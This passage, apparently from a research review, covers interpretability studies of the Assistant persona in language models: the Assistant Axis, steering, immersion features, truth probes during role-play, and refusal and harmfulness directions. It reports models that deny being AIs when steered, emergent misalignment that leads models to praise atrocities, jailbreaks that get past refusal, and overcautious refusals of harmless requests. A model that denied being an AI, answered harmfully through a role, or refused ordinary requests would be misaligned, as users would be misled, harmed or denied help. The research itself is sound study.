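| Qwen 3 32B | Says it is Qwen | Mostly humans with names and careers | Some human life stories, some mystical prose |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Often sounds human, but tends to admit to being an AI when asked | Human and nonhuman characters about equally | Theatrical, mystical prose |

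For example, when Qwen played an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama, playing an engineer, first said it was a language model as well as an engineer, but after steering it denied being a language model.

Steering probably weakened the model's identity as an AI, and the model then invented details that suited an economist, including a birthplace in São Paulo. The axis is an average over hundreds of characters, so it can't have supplied that birthplace. This explanation would also explain why the same kind of steering produced human personas in Qwen and software-like ones in Gemma. Lu and colleagues measured this readiness to take on another identity and call it "role susceptibility".

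The mystical prose is harder to interpret. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the work that extreme role-play may produce it whatever the role. But it appeared under the strongest steering, where hidden states are most likely to leave their normal range, so it could also be a side effect of such strong steering. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen along the first component instead, it produced more human life stories and less mysticism. The invented biographies are therefore better evidence about ordinary role-play than the mystical prose.

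The test also began with models that mostly still spoke as the Assistant and pushed them away from it, whereas a captain who breaks character begins far from the Assistant and returns. There is less evidence about movement towards the Assistant. Anthropic reports that steering models in that direction made them more resistant to role-playing prompts and, in a separate experiment with harmful characters, made their answers less harmful. A closer test would push captains who were firmly in character towards the Assistant by a natural amount and count how many said they were AIs.

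### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues found signs that part of the axis exists before post-training. They took the axes from two chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and used them to steer the corresponding base models.

The researchers gave each base model sentence openings to continue, some about purpose, such as "My job is to", and others about character, such as "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength. As they steered towards the Assistant, the speaker in the continuations was more often someone like a therapist or consultant, and less often someone with a religious purpose. Descriptions such as friendly, kind and helpful became more common. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

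This direction therefore already distinguished some kinds of people from others in the base models. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful, harmless human characters and that post-training adds further associations, including being an AI. If so, the two most familiar signs of breaking character may come from different stages of training. The captain's shift to a patient, professional manner could come from what the model learned from human writing, while "I am a language model" could depend more on post-training. The steering experiment is consistent with this, but it didn't test the two signs separately.

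In a second comparison, with Gemma alone, they fed the chat model's role-play responses to the base model and repeated the analysis on its hidden states. For every role, the vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the first components agreed at 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both models were reading the same text, which the chat model had written. It shows that the base model can tell the characters apart in much the same way when it reads them, but not that it would have played them the same way.

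*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* supports the idea that such directions form early in training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 publicly released snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, taken throughout its pre-training. The snapshots couldn't reliably follow a system message, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the text.

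Researchers could extract working trait vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions but could still steer the finished chat model. The vector for evil reached full strength early, while the one for humour barely worked by the end of pre-training. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the model expressed a trait. Its expression of evil and sycophancy fell when developers trained it on preferences between pairs of answers.

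Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits, none of which was the Assistant. Their result makes it more plausible that the Assistant Axis forms early, but showing when it forms would require extracting the axis itself from the same snapshots.

### Equal scores, different speakers

The angel and the demon have about the same score on the axis, although the demon gives more harmful answers. The two-number example shows how this can happen. The states (1, 3) and (3, 6) both score −0.83, because 1 × 3 − 3 × 2 and 3 × 3 − 6 × 2 are both −3. But the two states are √13 apart, as far as the Assistant's average is from the average role. The difference between them doesn't affect the score because it is at right angles to the axis. With thousands of numbers instead of two, there are thousands of such directions, and one of them may separate angels from demons.

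A high score doesn't prove that the Assistant is speaking either. The planner is one of the 50 roles near the Assistant end, yet when Llama played a planner without any steering and a user asked its name, it answered Ethan Thompson. A character can be calm, methodical and professional, and so resemble the Assistant in most respects, while claiming to be a person. If the captain's score rises, the model may have dropped the role, or it may still be playing the captain and explaining how to read a chart. Researchers need to read the reply to tell which.

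The axis may also fit some characters badly because it is a straight line. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded hidden states for about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that the personas lay on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. A straight line between two characters on such a surface can pass through regions that contain no characters, much as a straight line between two distant cities passes through the Earth.

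Xu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by taking one persona and using distances between hidden states to predict which of two others behaved more like it. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from straight-line distance were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using distance along the curved surface raised this to 68.2%, and the other two models showed similar gains.

Neither figure is high, even though the researchers chose easy comparisons. In each one, one candidate was among the 5% of personas that behaved most like the first persona, and the other was among the 20% that behaved least like it. Internal distance of either kind is therefore a rough guide to how two characters will act. It may be a worse guide for a fictional character, such as a captain, than for a professional persona, such as a consultant, because professional personas formed dense clusters while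 fictional characters tended to lie in isolated regions that spread away from one another. Lu and colleagues had themselves called the assumption that the Assistant is a straight direction "likely flawed".

### Rebuilding the axis elsewhere

The method holds up well when other researchers repeat it. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, about as close as two of their own runs were to each other (0.969). They also tried the persona-vector recipe, contrasting the Assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis, and the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.831 with the published axis. The axis therefore doesn't depend much on the exact list of characters, at least in English.

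The axis depends much more on the language. Yoo and colleagues translated the roles and questions into 30 other languages and built an axis for each. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Noise explains only a little of this difference, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Their axes were also longer, meaning that the Assistant and the characters lay farther apart.

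Chinese was an exception. Its axis was the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English, but its similarity to the English axis was only 0.621. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's Chinese Assistant may include something the English one lacks, such as stricter adherence to rules, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

These differences affect what a score means. Lu and colleagues set a threshold near the English Assistant's typical score for activation capping, a method of keeping a model close to the Assistant. Yoo and colleagues measured the model's default state in the other 30 languages along the English axis, and all of them scored below that threshold. A model speaking as the Assistant in Swahili could therefore look as if it had begun to play a character. The Swahili Assistant may really be less distinct from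 other characters, or an axis built from English may not measure Swahili accurately. Machine translation may also have contributed to the low scores, since no native speakers checked the prompts.

Zhong and Li also rebuilt the axis in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found it nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, which bears on whether refusing and returning to the Assistant are the same process. Lu and colleagues' own three models had 27 to 70 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model even in January 2026. All three answered without first reasoning at length, although Qwen has a reasoning mode that Lu and colleagues turned off.

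Companies don't release the hidden states of most commercial models, so outside researchers can't compute the axis and have to judge from behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) did this for 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found substantial persona drift in some but not in others. Outside researchers can't check whether those models also moved along an internal axis.

*Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to study the Assistant and its personas, builds a similar axis from Assistant and role-play responses. It treats the axis "only as a measurement scale" and does not claim that it is the one true direction of the Assistant. The researchers inject individual features into the model and measure how far the hidden states in later layers move along the axis.

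Adding any direction that overlaps with the axis raises or lowers the score by simple arithmetic, even if the rest of the model doesn't respond. In the two-number example, adding (1, 0) to any state raises its score by 0.83. The researchers estimate this automatic change from randomly chosen features and subtract it. The remaining change comes from the model's later layers and can show whether a feature helps to bring the Assistant back.

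## What remains of the Assistant during role-play

A low score on the Assistant Axis shows that a model playing a ship's captain is far from the Assistant, but not whether the Assistant is gone. The model may keep much of what makes it the Assistant and add the captain's voice, history and aims, in which case it could break character just by dropping what it added. Or the captain may have replaced the Assistant altogether, and the model would have to rebuild the Assistant in the middle of a conversation.

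*Many Are My Names*, which Adelaide Danilov and three colleagues published in August 2026, most directly tests what remains of the Assistant during role-play. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that the Assistant shares with the characters a model plays.

### Four characters and 42,500 replies

Danilov and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters and 34 layers. They compared three settings. In the Assistant setting, the model had no assigned persona. In the Roleplay setting, an instruction told it to play Jamy, a janitor at a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot in a factory; or a dog called Poppy. In the Story setting, a user asked it to write a story in which a character expresses an emotion.

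The researchers expected strong feelings to make the differences between speakers clearer, so they rewrote each of 100 everyday remarks in 75 ways, directing each of 25 emotions at the model, at the user and at someone else. That gave 7,500 samples for the Assistant and 30,000 for the four characters. Another 5,000 came from stories, which combined 200 topics with the 25 emotions. Each of the 42,500 samples included a 50-token reply.

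The researchers recorded features at layers 9, 17 and 22, on tokens where information about the speaker seemed likely to collect: the five formatting tokens between the user's turn and the model's, each "you" in the user's message and each "I" in the reply. This produced 11,755 features at layer 9 and more than twice as many at each of the other layers. They discarded features that were rarely active, were about equally common everywhere, or disappeared when they reworded the instruction, for example from "You are" to "You're".

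The researchers then steered the model with each remaining feature, adding it in one run and subtracting it in another. They used 12 new prompts, of which four addressed the Assistant, four set up a character and four asked for a story. They sampled three replies per prompt in each direction, which gave 72 steered replies per feature. A judge model compared these with unsteered replies and described the most consistent change. The researchers kept a feature if this change appeared in at least 10 of 12 replies in at least two of the six combinations of prompt type and direction. This left 108 features at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

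Passing this test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the steering was so strong that almost any direction changed the text. Of 50 random directions tried at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 passed. However, 15 of the real features made the model behave like the Assistant, and none of the random directions did.

### Features that bring out the Assistant

Four of the 15 features, all at layer 9, bring back the Assistant as a commentator when amplified. One test prompt cast the model as Lyra, an elven archivist, and asked her to introduce herself. Without steering, the model described Lyra adjusting her spectacles and greeting the visitor. When the researchers amplified one of these features, the model began "Okay, let's start with the assumption that you are Lyra" and went on to discuss her personality. This resembles breaking character to comment on the role.

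Another six features give a character the Assistant's habits without changing who the character is. When one of them was amplified, Lyra kept asking whether the visitor had any questions. Others make characters comfort the user or offer to help. A captain does much the same when he gradually becomes more like the Assistant but keeps his name.

The last five give characters an AI identity. Three are at layer 9 and have broad effects, such as making a character call itself a language model. The one at layer 17 only makes self-descriptions sound slightly more like an AI's. The one at layer 22 represents a specific fact, that the speaker is Gemma and was made by Google. Even that one didn't simply replace the character with Gemma. Lyra still gave her own name, but she described herself as an assistant in a library that spanned "three vast models".

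The features therefore become more specific with depth. They affect who is speaking and what the speaker is doing at layer 9, mostly habits at layer 17, and single facts or traits at layer 22. Features for the characters themselves, by contrast, are scarce at layer 9 and more numerous in later layers, where Poppy has features for cuteness and fidgeting. Poonia and Jain found a similar order by another method in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*. Early layers turned the words that name a persona into richer representations, which attention in the middle layers used to shape the answer.

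The table gives the percentage of samples in which five of the 15 features were active.

| Effect when amplified | Layer | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes an overeager assistant | 9 | 82.5 | 7.0 | 16.8 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| Calls itself an AI or language model | 9 | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| Comforts the user | 17 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
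| Says it is there to help and chat | 17 | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| Says it is Gemma, made by Google | 22 | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 |

Some features that are active in the Assistant stay active when the model plays a character, though unevenly. The robot's high scores are weak evidence of this, since a feature for being artificial fits a robot anyway. The janitor is stronger evidence because nothing about a man who sweeps a CD shop suggests an AI. The AI feature at layer 9 was still active in 74.3% of his samples, while the feature for being Gemma was active in only 11.0%. This pattern is what one would expect if Assistant traits leak into whatever the model plays, a possibility that Marks and colleagues had left open, and not if playing a character turned the Assistant off.

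The summoning features, by contrast, are mostly active outside the Assistant setting. The one that made the model discuss Lyra was active in every Story sample and in none of the Assistant or Roleplay samples, so the researchers introduced its activity artificially when they amplified it during role-play. A second summoning feature was active in 62.2% of the janitor's samples. Ordinary activity in that feature is presumably not enough to summon the Assistant, because the Assistant would otherwise have interrupted the janitor most of the time.

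Danilov and colleagues also tested whether steering had simply garbled the instruction that sets up the character, by letting the character reply first and steering afterwards. Three of the four summoning features still brought out the Assistant, so they can displace a character who is already speaking. This worked only when the steering covered at least part of a later user message. Steering the model's own reply wasn't enough. The model may therefore select the next speaker while processing the user's message.

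A companion post, *The Assistant in Disguise* (2026), suggests that the summoning features may concern the model's task. When the task changes, the model stops constructing the character. On this account, the features interrupt the captain rather than activate the Assistant directly, and the Assistant appears because it is the default speaker when no other has been set up.

### Immersive Simulation Mode

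No surviving feature had the sole effect of making a speaker talk like the Assistant. This is odd, because the style is easy to recognise and one would expect to find such a feature throughout the Assistant setting. Danilov and colleagues concluded that the model produces the Assistant's style when something else is switched off.

The researchers reached this conclusion by studying features that make text vivid and literary. For 11 of these features, subtracting the feature made the prose plainer and also brought back the Assistant's manner or its commentary. Subtracting any of the 11 also moved hidden states towards the Assistant in most later layers, as measured on the researchers' own version of the Assistant Axis, and adding it moved them towards the characters. These shifts remained after the researchers allowed for the change that adding or subtracting a feature automatically causes.

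Two of these features, 4360 and 133, both at layer 9, separated the settings especially well. The researchers treat them as parts of what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, a state in which the model speaks as a character rather than about one. Each percentage below is the share of samples in which the feature was active on at least one token.

| Feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Story on request | Continuing a given story |
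|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4360 | 7.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 20.5 |
| 133 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Feature 4360 behaves like a starting signal. It is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens, typically near the start of the reply, and is usually inactive when the model continues a story opening without being asked. Feature 133 stays active through long stretches of a character's speech. This feature was least common for Jane, the teacher, who also sounds most like the Assistant.

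Suppressing feature 133 changed Lyra from an elf in a moss-green robe into someone who said "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." Suppressing both features had the strongest effect. The researchers describe the result as the Assistant attempting to portray a character. This fits the style, but "I" still refers to Lyra. In the terms used for the captain, she has faded towards the Assistant without fully breaking character. The two features seem to control how deeply the model performs a role, but whether it calls itself an AI depends at least partly on other features.

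The mode can also turn on when nobody has asked for a character. Feature 133 was active in 23% of the Assistant samples in which users expressed stress and in 16.2% of those in which they expressed anger. It could also become active when a user was playful. One user called the model a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle a quarrel over a shared drive, and in its reply the model adjusted its "digital spectacles". With feature 133 suppressed, the model just asked what the disagreement was about.

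In a small follow-up, another model played an emotional user in 12 ten-turn conversations with each of Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma entered the mode at once. Llama began at zero and reached the level typical of its role-played characters by the fourth turn. In one Llama conversation, the user started out worried about laying kitchen tiles, and by the tenth turn the model was describing how it held the user close and guided their hand to the putty knife. Neutral conversations produced almost no activity in either model.

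Llama repeatedly refused on safety grounds in three of the emotional conversations, even though its immersion feature was active. Danilov and colleagues suggest that some other mechanism, perhaps one for refusal, can mask or override immersion. They don't claim that the features they found are necessary for immersion, sufficient for it or the only ones involved.

### Why stories are different

When the model narrates a story, its characters mostly lack the Assistant features found in role-played characters. At layers 17 and 22, the features that bring out the Assistant were almost completely inactive in stories. Amplifying the features for the Assistant's habits changed role-played characters but not story characters, with one exception at layer 22. Immersive Simulation Mode was active in both role-play and stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character combines the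 Assistant's core, immersion and the character's own traits, while a story character has the immersion without the core.

Part of this contrast may come from the conversations themselves. The janitor was answering a user who had just expressed an emotion, whereas the story-writing model had been asked for a story. That request contains little to activate a feature for comforting the user, whether or not the Assistant is present. A fairer comparison would give one character the same upset visitor twice, once in role-play and once as dialogue inside a story. The researchers deliberately used different characters in the two settings so that features tied to a particular character wouldn't inflate the overlap.

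Their filter also limits what they could have found. For each feature, it measured how evenly activity was spread over six categories: the Assistant, the four characters and Story. If pᵢ is category i's share of the total, the evenness score is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 6.

The researchers discarded any feature that scored above 0.95. This cutoff removes a feature equally common in the Assistant, all four characters and stories, which scores 1, but keeps one that is equally common in the Assistant and the characters and absent from stories, which scores ln 5 / ln 6, or about 0.90. The method can therefore find what the Assistant shares with role-played characters and not with stories, but it would miss anything all six have in common.

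Danilov and colleagues found the same main pattern when they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained. Features for the Assistant's habits and AI identity were active in an average of 74.2% of Assistant samples and 56.4% of role-play samples, but in no more than 0.1% of stories. A single feature at layer 15 did much of what features 4360 and 133 did in Gemma. It was active in none of the Assistant samples, but in at least 99.8% of the samples for each character and for requested stories.

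The repeat used the same emotional remarks and filters, so it can't resolve the objections to either. The researchers also didn't test the summoning effect on Llama, so the finding that steering must overlap a later user message rests on Gemma alone.

### What the model treats as true

If the Assistant stays underneath a character, its knowledge should probably stay too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using 15 historical personas with beliefs now known to be wrong, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. They ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B.

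With a detailed system message, the model adopted the identity every time. The researchers asked each persona five questions about details such as its name, birthplace and occupation, asking each question five times, and a judge model accepted all the answers as in character. Answers to open-ended questions about the persona's outlook scored lower, averaging 59 out of 100.

To examine the model's hidden states as well as its answers, Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states for 800 true and 800 false statements. The probe estimates whether the hidden state for a new statement is more like those for true statements or those for false ones. They then compared two sets of claims that are both false today. Darwin would have accepted the claims in one set, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and rejected those in the other. If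 the model had taken on Darwin's beliefs, the hidden states for the claims he accepted should have started to resemble those for true statements.

The system message lowered the probe's scores both for claims that a persona would have accepted and for claims it would have rejected. Scores for the accepted claims fell by 0.86 less on the probe's raw scale. This difference appeared for all 15 personas, so the character did have some effect. But the accepted claims stayed close to the rejected ones and didn't cross into the region of true statements. The model said what Darwin would say but, by this measure, still represented much of it as false.

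Training can affect a model more deeply than a system message can. Three kinds of training were compared. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in a character's voice. Character training started with a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then taught the model to prefer answers that fit it and to describe itself as that character. The third kind used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model broadly malicious. The truth scale in the table runs from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones.

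| Training | Reported shift towards "true" | Defends a false claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three shifts aren't strictly comparable. The first is the change in a persona's false beliefs from before to after training. The second is the gap between beliefs the persona would have accepted and those it would have rejected. The third is for different statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

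The figure for character training also comes from layer 30, where the original model's probe did no better than chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked well, the gap was 0.201 after character training and −0.029 after persona fine-tuning. This is good evidence that character training goes deeper than persona fine-tuning. The comparison with emergent misalignment is looser, although Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment still produced a larger shift than a character trained with the same recipe and number of examples.

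After the model stated a false belief, the researchers challenged it mildly by replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models with persona fine-tuning usually backed down, but they often did so in character. A model playing Darwin, for example, could give up the aether and still speak as Darwin. Counting every retraction as a return to the Assistant would therefore overestimate how often the Assistant came back.

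The probe may not measure belief. It may partly track how plausible or familiar a sentence is, and the main test applied it to claims in the user's message, not to claims the character was asserting. Results were similar when the claims were placed in the model's own turn. A claim's score also weakly predicted whether the model would defend it. The defence rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above.

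In the captain example, this suggests that a model can recommend a dangerous old remedy while its hidden states still mark the claim behind it as false. The model probably still has the knowledge the Assistant would need to object. But that knowledge belongs to the model as a whole, so its presence doesn't show that the Assistant is still there as a speaker.

### A preschooler and the square root of 27

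A small study by Kauvar (2025) examines how playing a character can keep a model from giving an answer it would otherwise give. It appeared in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early results from Anthropic's interpretability team. Kauvar told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, called this a problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, or when told that it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

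Kauvar used an attribution graph, which maps how a model's features influence one another as it responds to one prompt. In the graph, "preschool student" activated features for preschool-age children, though the prompt gave no age, and these activated features for role-playing as a child. Together they strengthened a feature for "I don't know", as did a separate feature for problems that can't easily be solved. This difficulty feature was also active for the graduate student, who answered correctly, so it couldn't block the answer alone. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answered. Amplifying it there made him more likely to say he didn't know.

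In this example, the character seems to be added to the Assistant. The instruction strengthened a route to "I don't know" that the model might not otherwise have used. Some of the features involved were active both on children's speech and on examples of the Assistant role-playing under instructions, which is consistent with the model representing the situation as the Assistant playing a child.

In a steering test, however, amplifying a single feature was enough to displace the Assistant's most basic statement about itself, at least in one answer. When asked how old it was, Haiku normally explained that it was Claude, an AI. When Kauvar amplified the first preschool feature throughout the prompt, Haiku replied that it was five.

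The graph covers one prompt and one model, and the team asks readers to treat the collection like preliminary results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. The graph also traces how the model adopts a character, so a graph for a conversation in which the preschooler suddenly said he was Claude might look quite different.

### Whether the Assistant ever left

This evidence suggests that the Assistant may remain present throughout the role-play, with the captain only a surface role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) adds support with a study of how Llama-3.1-70B judges which texts it wrote. The model summarised 30 news articles in the voices of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then read the summaries while playing each persona in turn and judged whether it had written them. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of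 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

G. looked for a rule that would predict these lopsided judgements. For personas very unlike the Assistant, the best one used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token:

advantage = entropy as the Assistant − entropy as the persona.

The pirate tended to claim a text if the model was more certain about its wording as the pirate than as the Assistant. Who had written the text mattered less. G. then replaced the Assistant in the formula with each of the other 22 personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant was one of the three best points of comparison out of 23.

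G. measured the Assistant's uncertainty in a separate run, with the model in its default persona. The formula can therefore predict a pirate's answer even if the model playing the pirate never uses the Assistant as a standard of comparison, although such a comparison would also explain the result. G. acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and that no circuit has been identified.

Shared features don't settle the matter either, because two speakers can use the same features. The Assistant, a teacher and a good captain would all comfort an upset person, and a model might well use one feature for all three. *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, a blog post about research on emotion in Claude, describes a similar case. The model had separate representations for whoever was speaking and for the other party, and it reused them for arbitrary speakers. The structure stayed the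 same when the researchers replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names. Danilov and colleagues say that a role-played character could be an altered Assistant, a new speaker made partly from shared parts, or something in between.

A model can represent an identity without speaking from it, as a real failure shows. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting as if Paul were somebody else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced this to the software around the model, which sent the instructions describing Paul only on the first turn of a session but kept the conversation history. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault after automated status checks, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, compared with none of the 20 in which the software sent the instructions every time.

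Some agents without the instructions chatted quite normally. When Fraile Navarro asked ten of them who was speaking, all identified themselves as Claude. Paul was still represented throughout the history, but "I" no longer meant Paul. Conversely, Assistant features could be active in every reply while "I" still meant the captain.

Paul's case is also the closest example here to a natural return to the Assistant, since nobody steered the model. But the instruction to be Paul had disappeared, whereas the captain drops his role while his instruction is still in force. The evidence is also purely behavioural, and Fraile Navarro leaves the study of the model's internal states when Claude took over to future work.

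None of these studies measures the summoning features, or features 4360 and 133, while a model drops a role on its own. The main Gemma dataset consists of opening replies only 50 tokens long. The ten-turn conversations track the Assistant as it drifts *into* immersion, and the steering experiments show only that strong steering can bring it back out. *The Assistant in Disguise* speculates that models may keep the Assistant's core partly so that they can "snap back" from a role, but adds that nobody knows how well the core survives a long conversation. If the summoning features cause natural breaks, they should be more active when the model reads the message that makes it drop the captain role than when it reads the messages it answers as the captain.

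## How role-play separates recognising harm from refusing

Suppose a user asks a model playing a captain for a dangerous remedy. To refuse, the model has to recognise that the request could hurt someone, and that recognition has to affect its reply. If the model provides the remedy, the role may have kept it from recognising the danger, or it may have recognised the danger and answered anyway. Most of the evidence from hidden states supports the second explanation.

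### A single direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden states on the template tokens that follow the user's request. At every layer and for each of those tokens, they subtracted the average state for 128 harmless requests from the average for 128 harmful ones. For each model, they kept the resulting direction that worked best in tests.

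Removing this direction from the hidden states sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't give any because yoga can be dangerous.

The direction may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have made the model refuse and then make up a reason, much as Qwen made up a birthplace in São Paulo when Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant. These explanations can't be separated with this method, because the models normally refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead.

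Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that refusal also involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, they used 11 sets of requests that a model might turn down. Some were harmful. Others were too vague to answer, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated it as a person with a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

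Yet steering with any of these directions had much the same effect. Stronger steering made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

Removing the direction for safety refusals had a more selective effect. Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but roughly 30% to 50% of refusals remained for the sets that weren't about safety. One of those sets contained requests that assume the model has a human life, which are closely related to asking the captain whether he is an AI. The captain's two reasons for breaking character may therefore depend on partly different components.

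Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to one kind. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that refusal features also overlap in function. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, some stayed inactive until the researchers suppressed others, then helped maintain the refusal. A single direction can therefore control refusal without being its only cause, because it may affect many features at once.

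The meaning of the individual features is less clear. Prakash and colleagues labelled features by the kinds of harmful request that activated them, but human annotators' labels matched theirs in only 13.42% of cases. Many features seemed to concern punctuation or computer code. The researchers left role-play to future work.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. For example, an overcautious model may refuse a harmless question about how to kill the lights in a bedroom because it contains the word "kill".

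Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such cases for three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read hidden states at the last token of the user's request and again at the last template token before the reply. At each position, they calculated

s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless),

where h is the hidden state for one request, and the two comparison points are the average states for harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it accepted. A positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones.

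At the end of the request, the scores reflected whether the request was harmful. They were mostly positive for harmful requests that the model went on to accept, and mostly negative for harmless requests that it went on to refuse. At the last token before the reply, only a few formatting tokens later, this pattern reversed, and the scores reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged only about 0.1. Adding either direction could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction caused refusals much less often in the other two models.

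Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task on which the directions would have different effects. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests did the opposite.

Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests left the answer at "No", which doesn't show much by itself because "No" was already the right answer and is also a word of refusal. Subtracting the direction was more informative, because it tended to produce "Certainly". Taken literally, that answer would mean the model was calling the question about bedroom lights dangerous because it had become less inclined to refuse. More likely, the direction affects the choice between words of agreement and words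 of refusal, not the judgement about harm.

The refusal directions for different kinds of harm were similar to one another, while the harmfulness directions varied more. This is compatible with Joad and colleagues' results on 11 sets, where the safety directions were also more similar to each other than to the directions for vague or impossible requests.

The harmfulness score can also help explain jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues calculated it for prompts that had got past a model's refusals. When harmful requests were placed inside a prewritten template, the score still marked all of the prompts as harmful for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but only 53.5% for Qwen2. For prompts that relied on persuasion, it marked between 41.6% and 75.0% as harmful across the three models. Some jailbreaks thus get past refusal with the harm signal largely intact, while others seem to weaken that signal too.

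In the same November 2025 collection as Kauvar's study of the preschooler, Goel and three colleagues at Anthropic examined how the two signals might interact. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When the user first stated a harmful purpose, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. In roughly 93% of these cases, however, a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one.

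The researchers traced much of the drop to a feature they call "refuse and redirect". This feature normally activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In these questions, it interacted with separate harm-detection features and made the model attend less to the correct option. Turning down the refuse-and-redirect feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Turning down the harm-detection feature on the correct answer didn't reliably restore accuracy, perhaps because the model detects harm through many features across many layers.

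The base model answered every question correctly even when the user stated a harmful purpose, so post-training presumably taught the model to withhold answers in this way. Goel and colleagues didn't test role-play, but they found a similar interaction when users list medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis. Haiku usually tells these users to see a doctor. The question about the sick sailor is much like these requests. If the captain role weakened the refuse-and-redirect feature but not the harm-detection features, the model could recommend the remedy while still detecting the danger.

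### Measuring both signals during role-play

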